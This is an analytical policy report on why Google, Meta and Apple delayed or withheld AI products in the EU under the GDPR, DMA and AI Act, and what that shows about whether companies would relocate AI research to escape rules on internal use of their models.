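# Withheld AI products and relocated AI research as responses to regulation

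## The question, and the ways a company can respond to a rule

Since 2023, Google, Meta, Apple and other US technology companies have delayed or withheld some of their AI products in the European Union. They often give European law as the reason. According to Euronews (2026), the laws they cite most are the EU's data protection rules, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. The main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, including to train AI models. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) makes designated large platforms open certain functions to competitors. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Most products still reach Europe on time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by four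 companies and finds that 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all.

Over the same years, the companies' research appears to have stayed where it was. People now cite that combination as evidence in an argument about a different sort of law, which would regulate how AI companies use their own models internally, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

The offshoring objection to such a law is that regulating internal use in one jurisdiction would push frontier development, the training of the most capable general-purpose models, to another. The government that passed the law might then have no control over that work. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a post by ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, calls moving development abroad an "obvious way" for US companies to keep building superintelligent AI when they cannot build data centres at home.

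Some people give little weight to companies' threats to leave over rules on internal use of AI, because companies that faced strict and costly rules in Europe withheld products but did not move their laboratories. Others take the same record as a warning. They argue that withholding products was the easiest way to avoid the European rules, and that it would not work against a rule on internal use.

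A related argument against regulation is that it would let foreign rivals pull ahead, even if no American laboratory relocated. According to Lawfare, many in Washington believe that China will not or cannot regulate its AI industry, so American rules would amount to unilateral disarmament. The article responds that China has regulated AI since 2021 and requires a security assessment before any public-facing generative service goes live.

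### Geofencing, relocation and internal use

Geofencing means making a product unavailable in one territory while offering it elsewhere. A company can do this by blocking users according to location, launching later in one region, or writing the exclusion into a licence. The licence matters most for models that anyone can download, because blocking a website would do little to restrict their use. In Axios' *Scoop* of July 2024, Meta said it would release its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, "but not in the EU". European companies could not build on the model either, although Meta was giving it an open licence.

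Relocation means moving research, training, testing or the staff who do them to another jurisdiction. A company that closes the London team training its speech models and sets up a replacement in Toronto has relocated that work. Moving only the legal headquarters does not count, because the researchers and machines can stay where they were.

Relocations range in size from moving a single testing programme to moving an entire company. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers the extreme case of a US company that wants to escape its government's leverage altogether. Such a company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and if it kept renting computing power from US cloud providers, the US government could still enforce restrictions through them.

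Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company, which can begin before the model has any customers. An engineer who asks an unreleased model to find a bug in the company's code is using it internally, and so is a research team that leaves the model running experiments overnight. Researchers also call this "internal deployment", which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. As an example of internal use, they cite Google, which in 2024 was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers.

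### The other responses open to a company

A company that dislikes a new rule can withhold the product or move the work, but it can also comply, redesign the product, delay it everywhere, contest the rule, or stop the regulated activity.

Compliance attracts the least news coverage of these responses. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which appeared while the AI Act was still a proposal, predicted that multinational companies would comply and would even offer some EU-compliant AI products outside the EU. It also said this prediction would fail if compliance made products more expensive or worse and many customers turned away, because the European market would then shrink and companies would be more willing to abandon it.

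A company can also limit a redesign to one region. In *Selective Confusion*, Picht, Nenadic and colleagues examined how the platforms covered by the DMA had changed their services, and how far beyond the EU those changes extended. Apple, Google and Booking mostly confined their changes to the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance extended some of theirs further, notably to Switzerland. Unlike geofencing, a redesign for Europe alone still gives Europeans the product, in an altered form.

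A worldwide delay is the hardest response to observe. If a company holds back a launch in every country until the product meets the strictest country's rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was for legal or engineering reasons. GovAI measured European delays relative to the US release, so its count would not include a worldwide delay.

Companies can contest a rule in court, in the legislature or before the regulator. Under the DMA, a company that meets every numerical threshold may still argue that, exceptionally, it does not satisfy the underlying requirements. Talk of leaving can also be a way to contest a rule. Redwood Research notes that AI companies have tried to use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation, which is one reason to distinguish announced moves from actual ones.

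A company can stop the activity a rule restricts without withholding the product. Axios reported that in June 2024 Meta was under orders to pause training on European users' data, which it had planned to take from public Facebook and Instagram posts. The following month, in a second response to the same dispute over the same law, Meta announced that it would withhold the multimodal models.

*AI regulation*, a legal study of competition and arbitrage between jurisdictions, models these choices as moves in a game. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its territory. Companies then either adapt their products or try regulatory arbitrage, arranging their affairs so that the rule no longer applies to them. The government can tolerate some evasion or switch to a regime that applies across borders. Some games end with the company leaving the jurisdiction altogether.

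### What brings a company under a rule

How well a given response works depends on the rule's trigger, meaning the fact that brings someone under it. Four kinds matter for AI.

A rule has a market trigger if it applies to companies because they sell or offer something in a territory. A toymaker in Ohio that sells dolls in France has to meet French safety requirements for those dolls, wherever its factory is. It can end that duty by no longer selling them there.

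A rule with a place trigger applies to those who act in a territory. A laboratory in Munich that cultures dangerous bacteria needs a German permit even if it has no German customers, but it would no longer need one if it did the work outside Germany. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, describes domestic AI regulation as having both triggers, binding foreign providers "only when they sell into or operate within the territory".

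A company trigger applies a rule based on what kind of company the developer is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, published a proposal for regulating frontier AI this way, with duties that might begin once a developer's yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount. The duties would cover the developer's activities as a whole, including those that have little to do with any particular model's properties. The developer could escape them by cutting its spending below that amount. In practice, a legislature also needs the company to have some connection to its territory, such as an office or sales there, so a company trigger is usually combined with another kind of trigger.

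The fourth trigger is the user's nationality. US export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens controlled files at her desk in California, the law treats her employer as having exported them to India. The employer must either obtain permission or keep her away from the files.

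When a company outside the EU offers a service to people in the EU, the GDPR applies because of their location, not their nationality, as Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains. The provision therefore covers a Canadian tourist in Rome but not an Italian living in Toronto.

### How three EU laws apply to companies based abroad

Article 3 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers companies in two main cases. A company with an office or other establishment in the Union must follow the regulation whenever it handles personal data as part of that establishment's work, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". A company whose Dublin office runs its European business therefore cannot avoid the regulation by putting its servers in Texas. A company with no establishment in the Union must follow the regulation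 when it processes the data of people there in connection with offering them goods or services, or with monitoring their behaviour there. The goods or services need not be paid for, so a Californian start-up that offers a free chatbot to users in Spain is covered.

Whether the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) covers a service depends on both the company that offers it and where its users are. Under Article 1(2), the law applies to certain services that "gatekeepers" offer to users in the Union, "irrespective of the place of establishment or residence of the gatekeepers". A gatekeeper is a company that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated because of its size and position. The services include search engines, social networks, operating systems and virtual assistants.

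For designation, the law presumes that a company qualifies if it passes these tests:

- It had a yearly turnover in the Union of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it provides the same service in at least three member states.
- That service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union in each of the last three financial years.

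The company must notify the European Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it a gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper has six months to comply once the Commission has listed the service. A company cannot avoid the thresholds by splitting its business among subsidiaries, because the law counts all linked enterprises as one undertaking. When citizens ask whether the law is aimed at Americans, the Commission answers that it applies to any company meeting the thresholds, "regardless of origin".

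The AI Act relies mainly on a market trigger. Article 2(1)(a), as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". Under the Act, placing a product or model on the market means first making it available in the Union in the course of business, with or without charge. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change that paragraph of Article 2.

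In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on what this means for general-purpose models. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists among their examples a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, a download from a public repository, and an API, which lets other companies' software call a model. If a developer supplies its model to a firm outside the Union, and that firm builds it into a product for the European market, the developer generally still counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the other firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties. A licence clause that excludes Europe can therefore shift duties under the Act to another firm, as well as keep European users away.

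A company that withholds a product from the Union may still be subject to the Act. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers in other countries when people use a system's output in the Union. The provision would cover a company in Ohio that runs a recruitment system on its own servers and sends only the ranking of candidates to an employer in Milan.

### Why moving a laboratory does not free a product

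Suppose a company trains a model in San Francisco, offers it to Europeans as a chatbot, and then moves the entire laboratory to Singapore. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act applies both before and after the move because the company is placing the model on the Union market. The GDPR's second limb still covers the company because it still offers a service to people in the Union. If the company is a gatekeeper under the DMA, it remains one because none of the DMA's numerical tests depends on where its researchers work.

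The EU anticipated that companies might train models abroad to avoid its copyright rules while still selling in Europe. *Recital 106* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, states that any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Its stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright standards abroad. A recital explains a law but does not itself create duties.

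When a rule applies because a company sells in the European market, relocating research is expensive and doesn't change the company's duties. Geofencing the product out of Europe ends or limits those duties, but the company gives up European sales. Under such rules, leaving the research in place was cheaper even for a company willing to move it.

Under a place trigger, a rule applies to experiments that a company runs on a state's territory, so the company is still bound even if it withholds the resulting product from every country. Moving the experiments abroad would end the duty, unless the law had a second trigger that still covered the company. The AI Act has put little pressure on laboratories to move, since it exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

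## Google's Bard chatbot, held back from the EU in 2023

Google unveiled Bard, its rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT, in February 2023, and by March people in the United States and the United Kingdom could use it. The Irish technology news site Silicon Republic reported that in May Google moved Bard to a new language model, PaLM 2, dropped the waiting list and opened it to more than 180 countries and territories. None was in the EU. According to Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns*, Google promised on a support page to add countries gradually, "in a way that is consistent with local regulations and our AI principles".

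Google then planned to launch Bard in the EU in the week of 13 June. On 13 June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google under the GDPR, announced that "Bard will not now launch this week". Its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the commission had not had "any detailed briefing nor sight of a data protection impact assessment". The commission had asked Google for the missing documents and sent further questions, and was waiting for a reply. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July.

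The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Wait until the EU launch on 13 July 2023 |
|---|---|
| First access in the US and UK, March | about four months |
| Expansion to more than 180 countries, May | about two months |
| Google's own planned EU launch, week of 13 June | about four weeks |

Only the last four weeks of the delay followed from the regulator's intervention. Google had left the EU out in March, and it told the Irish authority of its launch plans only in May, according to Doyle's account in The Irish Times (2023). Google may have held back before then because it expected trouble under the GDPR, which Silicon Republic thought likely. Bard's limited range of languages explains little of the delay. It worked in three languages in May and in more than 40 by the time it reached the EU, but Google left out Ireland, where nearly everyone speaks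 English, while opening Bard to dozens of countries whose main language it could not yet handle.

### What Google changed

Doyle said that Google had made "a number of changes" before the launch, mainly to transparency and user controls. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), the changes let users find out how Google used their data, opt out of certain uses, control whether Google saved or deleted their conversations, and refuse to let Google review those conversations to improve Bard. Google also agreed to carry out a review and report to the authority after Bard had been running in the EU for three months, around mid-October.

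These are changes to notices and settings, and Google announced no retraining of the model. The location of Google's research was not at issue, and moving a laboratory would not have changed the company's duties. The episode therefore shows that Google would accept a short delay and some redesign to enter the European market, but it provides very little evidence about whether Google would move research if moving could free it from a rule.

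### Whether the regulator blocked the launch

Press accounts differ on who stopped Bard. Business Post's *EU launch of Google’s AI tool delayed by Irish regulator* reported that the authority had "blocked" Google's plans, whereas Clark (2023), in *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU*, wrote that Google had paused the rollout after the authority intervened. The regulator's account supports Clark. Doyle said in July that the authority had sent Google detailed questions "and Google paused the launch", and he mentioned no order or ban.

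The document at issue is a data protection impact assessment, which a company writes about itself. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when a planned use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly if the technology is new. According to the Data Protection Commission (2024), the company has to identify the risks, check that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and provide suitable safeguards. For a chatbot, that might mean working out who can read the conversations, how long the company keeps them, and what should happen when a user types in a neighbour's medical history.

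A company must complete the assessment before it starts processing the data, but it does not normally need the regulator's approval to launch. It must consult the regulator first only if the assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's contact with companies before a launch as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) rules out "advance approval of plans to any organisation". Bard's EU launch in July therefore did not mean that the regulator had found it lawful.

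Google could therefore have launched in June without answering the questions, but at considerable risk. The Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) describes tools ranging from recommending a pause to obtaining court orders. In 2024, the commission went to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' posts by X, formerly Twitter, to train its Grok model, and X agreed to suspend the practice. Dale Sunderland, one of the commissioners, said in the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* that companies mostly accept the commission's recommendations. Google's pause was voluntary in that nobody had ordered it, but Google knew that an order could follow.

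The Irish authority took the lead because Google has its European headquarters in Dublin. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads on data processing that crosses borders within the EU. Before adopting a formal decision, it must send a draft to the other national authorities concerned. They can object, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, settles any objections the lead authority does not accept. The lead authority can question a company before a launch without following this procedure, so one national authority could prompt Google to hold a product back from the whole EU by asking for documents.

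How early a company approaches the regulator also matters. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the later case of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant table. OpenAI told the authority of its plans in February 2025 and launched the product in the EU that July. Before the launch, the authority reviewed the impact assessment, asked for a technical demonstration and obtained clearer notices for users. Google gave at most about six weeks' notice for Bard and had not supplied an assessment by 13 June 2023. That late start probably caused some of Bard's delay, since the changes Google eventually made were modest.

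### Bard in Britain and ChatGPT in Italy

The UK kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, yet Bard had been available there since March. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted much the same information as its Irish counterpart. In a letter of 15 June 2023, two days after the Irish statement, the ICO (2023) asked Google for any impact assessments it had produced for Bard or PaLM 2. It also asked where Google had obtained the personal data used to train the model, how it filtered personal data out of Bard's answers, and how likely children were to use the service. It gave Google until 6 July to reply and warned that it might otherwise consider issuing a formal notice, which it would be an offence to ignore.

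Two regulators with nearly the same law asked for the same kind of document within the same week. British users had already had the chatbot for about three months, while users in the EU were still waiting. The text of the law cannot explain that difference. Google chose to launch first in the UK and to consult first in the EU, and its reasons are not public. It may have expected the EU authorities to be stricter, or judged that a mistake affecting 27 countries would harm it more than a mistake in one.

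OpenAI did not hold ChatGPT back from Europe. It released the chatbot in November 2022 without enforcing geographic limits, according to a news story on TRPlane. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The company had no European headquarters then, so no single authority took the lead and the Italian one could act alone. Its order applied only to Italy, so people elsewhere in the EU could keep using ChatGPT. By mid-June both Gizmodo and Business Post were describing the suspension as over.

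Google and OpenAI each withheld a chatbot from a territory because of the GDPR. Google held Bard back before its EU launch, after facing questions, and stayed out of the entire EU for about four months after Bard's first release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, then withdrew it from one country for a short time under an order. OpenAI's approach kept its chatbot available to more Europeans for longer, but it led to a formal ban on a product that people were already using.

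### The inquiry into how Google trained PaLM 2

On 12 September 2024, fourteen months after Bard reached the EU, the Irish authority announced a formal inquiry into Google's Dublin subsidiary, Google Ireland Limited, over PaLM 2, the model behind Bard. The authority is examining whether Google had to carry out an impact assessment before it used the personal data of people in the European Economic Area to develop the model, and whether it did so. The authority has not said that it is examining whether the training itself was lawful.

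By then Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini, which it launched in December 2023, as GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* pointed out. Google told Fortune (2024) that it took its GDPR obligations seriously and would work constructively with the authority. Article 83 of the GDPR caps the fine for failing to carry out an impact assessment at 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. GZERO Media and Fortune both gave the possible penalty as 4% of global annual revenue, which is the maximum for the most serious category of violations.

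Google answered the authority's first questions in October 2024, and the authority was still gathering information at the end of that year. It issued ten final decisions in 2025, none of them on PaLM 2, and its annual report does not list the case among the large cross-border inquiries that reached a key stage. No outcome appears to have been published since. Two years is not unusually long for such a case. An inquiry into Google's use of location data began in 2020 and ended in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026).

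The inquiry matters to the argument about relocation because of when the alleged duty arose. If Google had to carry out an assessment, it had to do so before it began using the data for training, and so before Bard was available to anyone in Europe. Keeping the chatbot out of the EU until July 2023 therefore could not have removed that duty. Moving the training might not have removed it either, because the GDPR covers processing tied to Google's Dublin office even when it happens abroad. It is less clear how far that covers the training of a general-purpose model, and the authority has been careful to refer to "any obligations that it may have had".

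The GDPR might not apply to training at all if the developer has no office or users in the EU and does not monitor people there, even if the training data includes text about Europeans. Such a developer could then keep its training, as well as its product, outside the regulation by withholding the product from the EU. Google could not do this while it kept its Dublin headquarters and its other European services.

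European regulators have since paid more attention to training. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion with criteria for using personal data to develop and deploy AI models. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened another inquiry, this one into X's use of public posts by people in the European Economic Area to train Grok.

These cases have put little pressure on developers to move. The authority began its PaLM 2 inquiry after Google had finished the model, and two years later it has not ordered Google to change anything. X gave up more when it stopped training on Europeans' posts in 2024, but Fortune noted that it continued to offer Grok in Europe. It could satisfy the regulator by excluding that data, without leaving the European market or moving its engineers.

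## Meta's multimodal Llama models, closed to European developers by licence

Like X, Meta had a dispute with European regulators about training on social media posts, but Meta responded by withholding a model, whereas X did not withhold Grok. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train future models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. According to Axios, Meta said it had sent users in the EU more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out, and planned to start training in June. It also said it had briefed EU regulators months earlier, received very little feedback and addressed that feedback.

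The opt-out caused much of the trouble. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent or the company's "legitimate interests". Meta relied on legitimate interests, which allow a company to use data without asking, as long as the person's own interests do not outweigh the company's and the person can object. A user's pictures, even those posted years earlier, would therefore be in the training data unless the user noticed the message and filled in a form. Data protection experts said that this broke European law, according to heise online's *Meta*, a German news report on the dispute.

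Axios wrote that Meta stopped in June under orders, whereas ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* described a pause that followed pressure from privacy groups. The Irish Data Protection Commission publicly welcomed Meta's "decision" to pause, so there was probably no formal order. About two weeks later, privacy regulators across Europe sent Meta dozens of questions. In mid-July, Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, and later ones, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

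### Text-only models and British users

Meta still promised European developers a larger text-only version of Llama 3, and it gave no public reason for treating text differently. The GDPR does not distinguish between text and images, so a post that names a neighbour and a photograph of him both contain personal data. Images may have worried Meta more because holiday pictures show the faces of people who never opened a Facebook account and so never received a notification. Meta also planned to use the multimodal models in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, where they would process images of whoever the wearer was looking at.

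Meta planned to release the multimodal models in the UK, despite the similar law there. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than regulators elsewhere to interpret existing law. But the June pause in Meta's training plans also covered British users, according to ITPro, and Meta intended to work with the British regulator, the ICO, before resuming. Meta had therefore paused its plans in both places before it announced the exclusion in July, so the pause alone cannot explain why only the EU lost the models. Meta seems to have been predicting what regulators would do next, and in Britain it had to deal with one regulator rather than the authorities of 27 countries.

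### What the licence says

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, with both text-only and multimodal models. Developers could download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own machines. This meant Meta could not exclude EU users by refusing to serve them, as Google had done with Bard, so it wrote the exclusion into the terms of use.

Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. Meta's *USE POLICY*, an acceptable use policy incorporated into the agreement, withholds these rights for multimodal models from people domiciled in the European Union and companies whose principal place of business is there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products or services that incorporate the multimodal models. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*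 has the same wording, apart from the version number.

The test is therefore where the developer is based, not where the product is sold. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how Meta applies it, and the cases below follow its answers:

| Who wants to use a multimodal Llama model | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| A start-up with its main office in Berlin | No |
| A programmer living in Lyon, for her own project | No |
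| The same programmer, at work for a Canadian company that employs her directly | Yes |
| A US company, using developers in its Dublin office | Yes |
| A US company's affiliate based in the EU | No |
| A customer in Madrid, using a US company's app built on the model | Yes |

The fourth and fifth cases can be hard to tell apart, because multinationals often employ their staff in Europe through local subsidiaries.

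When Meta announced the exclusion in July, Axios warned that it could stop companies outside the EU from offering products there that used the models. The published terms allow them to do so. A company in Seattle could build a photo-editing app on Llama 3.2 and sell it in Berlin, but a competitor based in Berlin could not build on the same model, even for its German customers. The clause also gave no one a reason to move research out of Europe, since a company based elsewhere could keep its engineers in the EU working with the models, and Meta itself has an AI laboratory in Paris.

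Permission to sell in Europe also affects who has duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a developer's duties shift to another firm if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Meta's clause would probably not count as such an exclusion, because Meta expressly allowed firms outside the EU to sell Llama-based products there.

### How far Meta can enforce the exclusion

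Meta backed the clause with a technical block. Just after the release, Durner's blog post *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quoted a notice on Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading open models, that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". A determined user could probably get round the block by connecting through another country or downloading a copy reposted by somebody outside the EU. The licence allows reposting as long as its terms are included with the model.

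Meta cannot see a model's inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded it. Public products are easier to spot because the licence requires them to display the words "Built with Llama". If Meta found a breach, it could terminate the agreement, require the user to delete the model, and sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. Meta would have little reason to pursue a student in Ghent. A bank in Frankfurt would probably avoid the model without any threat, because its lawyers check licences before its engineers install anything. The clause therefore mainly restrains companies that sell products openly or have a legal department.

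Some individual developers check the terms too. The clause also appears in the policy for Llama 3.3, which cannot read images. In a Hugging Face post titled *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, ptrdvn asked whether the clause covered that model. Meta's team answered that the model was text only.

### The European launch of Meta AI

Meta AI, the company's assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, was also unavailable in the EU in 2024. After the June pause, Meta said that without local information it could offer people only "a second-rate experience". It still launched the assistant in 41 European countries in March 2025, starting with a chat function in six languages (Meta, *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant*, 2025). McKay's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* reported that Meta had not trained it on any data from EU users. *EU AI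 Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the assistant reached the EU 18 months after it reached the US.

Meta could therefore enter the European market without European training data, though with a more limited product and after a long delay. But it kept the exclusion in Llama's licence when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, a few weeks after launching the assistant. The clause now covered more, because Llama 4 had no text-only version that European developers could use instead. Merien (2025), in *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models*, pointed out that Meta was offering the models as open source while excluding EU companies and residents.

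Later that month, Meta announced that it would start training on public posts by adults in the EU. The training began at the end of May, a few days after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Users could object, but Meta did not have to ask for their consent.

### The 2026 models

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. It kept the weights and ran the model in its own products, so it no longer needed a licence clause for people who download the model. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April as the date Meta placed Muse Spark on the Union market. Some Europeans probably waited longer to use it, since Linington (2026) reported that the upgraded assistant was starting in the US and would reach more countries in the coming weeks.

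The summary lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data, along with people's conversations with the model. According to the summary, the data include official EU languages, but it does not separate Europeans' posts from anyone else's. It names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider. In 2024, Meta had treated offering the EU a multimodal model trained partly on its users' posts as too uncertain to attempt.

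Meta has also returned to publishing weights. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. A much larger multimodal model followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the larger model's licence as having "limited commercial terms" and mentions no exclusion for the EU. Nebius, a Dutch company, was among the firms offering the model from the first day. Under the Llama clause, it would have needed a separate agreement to do so.

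Meta now holds back its strongest models from developers everywhere. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, said the company would generally not open-source them "because of both safety and capabilities", and did not give European law as a reason. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the AI Act rewards this split between open and closed models. The Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The exemption may not explain much of Meta's decision, because a licence with commercial restrictions might not count as free and open.

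Europeans still wait for some products. Meta's Muse agent, an app that carries out tasks for its user, reached the iPhone around early September 2026. *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure* (Ogouchi, 2026) reported that it was still available only in the US and Canada a month later. It began rolling out across the EU in December, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026). Europeans therefore waited roughly three months for Muse, compared with 18 months for the Meta AI assistant.

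### Legal uncertainty or pressure on regulators

Meta said in 2024 that it could not tell what European regulators would allow, and the timing supports that explanation. Meta announced the exclusion within weeks of pausing its training plans and receiving the regulators' questions. The European Data Protection Board did not issue its opinion on AI models until December 2024. After Meta resumed training in 2025, it brought multimodal models to the EU within a year.

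The sequence also fits Meta pressing for a concession and getting one. In its July statement, Meta did not cite a provision of any law, and heise online could not tell whether the obstacle was the AI Act, the DMA or the GDPR. Axios reported that it was the GDPR. Meta also complained that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data, so its statement was partly an argument for equal treatment. In February 2025, while the exclusion was still in force, Meta said it was ready to take its complaints about European regulation directly to the US president.

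The wording of the clause is better evidence, because it can be compared with the law that Meta was worried about. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU, yet the clause does not exclude developers there. This was probably not an oversight, because the Llama 3.2 licence refers elsewhere to "the EEA or Switzerland" in setting out which Meta company is party to the agreement. If Meta feared that regulators would find the models themselves unlawful, it is also odd that the company let American firms sell products containing them to Europeans. The clause did little to keep the models from European consumers, but it shut out European developers, who could be expected to complain to their governments.

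Part of this may have an innocent explanation. By refusing rights to developers in the EU, Meta avoided supplying them with the models through its Irish subsidiary, the company European regulators can reach most easily. Not restricting other firms' products would then have been a way to limit the damage to Meta's customers. This does not explain the treatment of Norway, where the Irish subsidiary was also the licensor.

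Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, declined to discuss Meta's decision but said in Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty* that companies were responsible for making their services comply with the law. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said of such delays in general that "consumers are not missing out" if companies cannot guarantee that their products respect the law. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, said that people do not generally expect companies to train AI on their public posts. Pant and Sardeli defended the rules but did not address Meta's narrower complaint that regulators were taking too long to clarify them.

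Legal uncertainty probably explains why Meta held the models back in 2024, and a wish to put pressure on regulators helps to explain why it drew the boundary where it did. Neither motive gave Meta a reason to move its research, since the GDPR would still have covered its use of Europeans' posts if it had trained the models elsewhere. Meta also gave up almost no licence fees by excluding European developers, because it licensed Llama free of charge to all but the very largest companies. A company's willingness to withhold a free model is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rule that restricted its own use of its best model.

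## Apple Intelligence and Siri AI, withheld under the Digital Markets Act

Apple's disputes with the EU affect the iPhone, its most important product. They concern the Digital Markets Act, rather than the GDPR, which led Google and Meta to hold back Bard and the Llama models. Three times since 2024, Apple has launched major AI features in the US while keeping them off European iPhones. The features from the first two launches reached the EU within about five months. The latest, a new version of its Siri assistant, was still unavailable on iPhones there in early December 2026.

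### What the interoperability duty requires

Interoperability means that one company's product can work with another's. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to provide it, but only for operating systems and virtual assistants that the European Commission has listed in the company's gatekeeper designation. The Commission listed iOS, the iPhone's operating system, in September 2023. The iPad's system, iPadOS, had too few users to meet the law's thresholds, but the Commission can list such a service after a market investigation, and it did so in April 2024. It has not listed macOS, which runs Apple's Mac computers, or visionOS, which runs its Vision Pro headset.

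On a listed system, Apple must give other companies effective access, free of charge, to the hardware and software features that its own services and devices can use. If an iPhone connects to Apple's AirPods as soon as their owner opens the case, a rival headphone maker can ask for its own headphones to connect just as easily.

Any company that provides services or hardware can submit a request, from a two-person app developer to Google. Apple complains in *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) that large companies keep requesting sensitive data, such as the full content of users' notifications or a list of every Wi-Fi network a user has joined. Such a list could reveal a visit to a particular hospital or courthouse.

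Apple may protect the integrity of its system with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", but it must justify them. The provision does not list privacy as a separate ground for refusal, although a company that receives personal data must still follow the GDPR. Apple says the Commission has not accepted privacy and security concerns as valid reasons to refuse a request. In a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, Apple said the Commission treats these concerns as "irrelevant factors".

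The duty requires equal treatment, so the access Apple owes rivals depends on what it allows its own products to do. Apple can therefore lawfully avoid opening a new feature to rivals in Europe by leaving it out of iPhones there.

### Why an AI assistant is a hard case

Apps on an iPhone are largely isolated from one another. A weather app cannot read the messages in a chat app, and a game cannot send an email. An assistant is useful because it can work across apps. If someone asked it to move a dinner booking to an hour after her sister's flight lands, it would have to find the flight in her messages, look up the arrival time, change the booking in a restaurant app and update her calendar.

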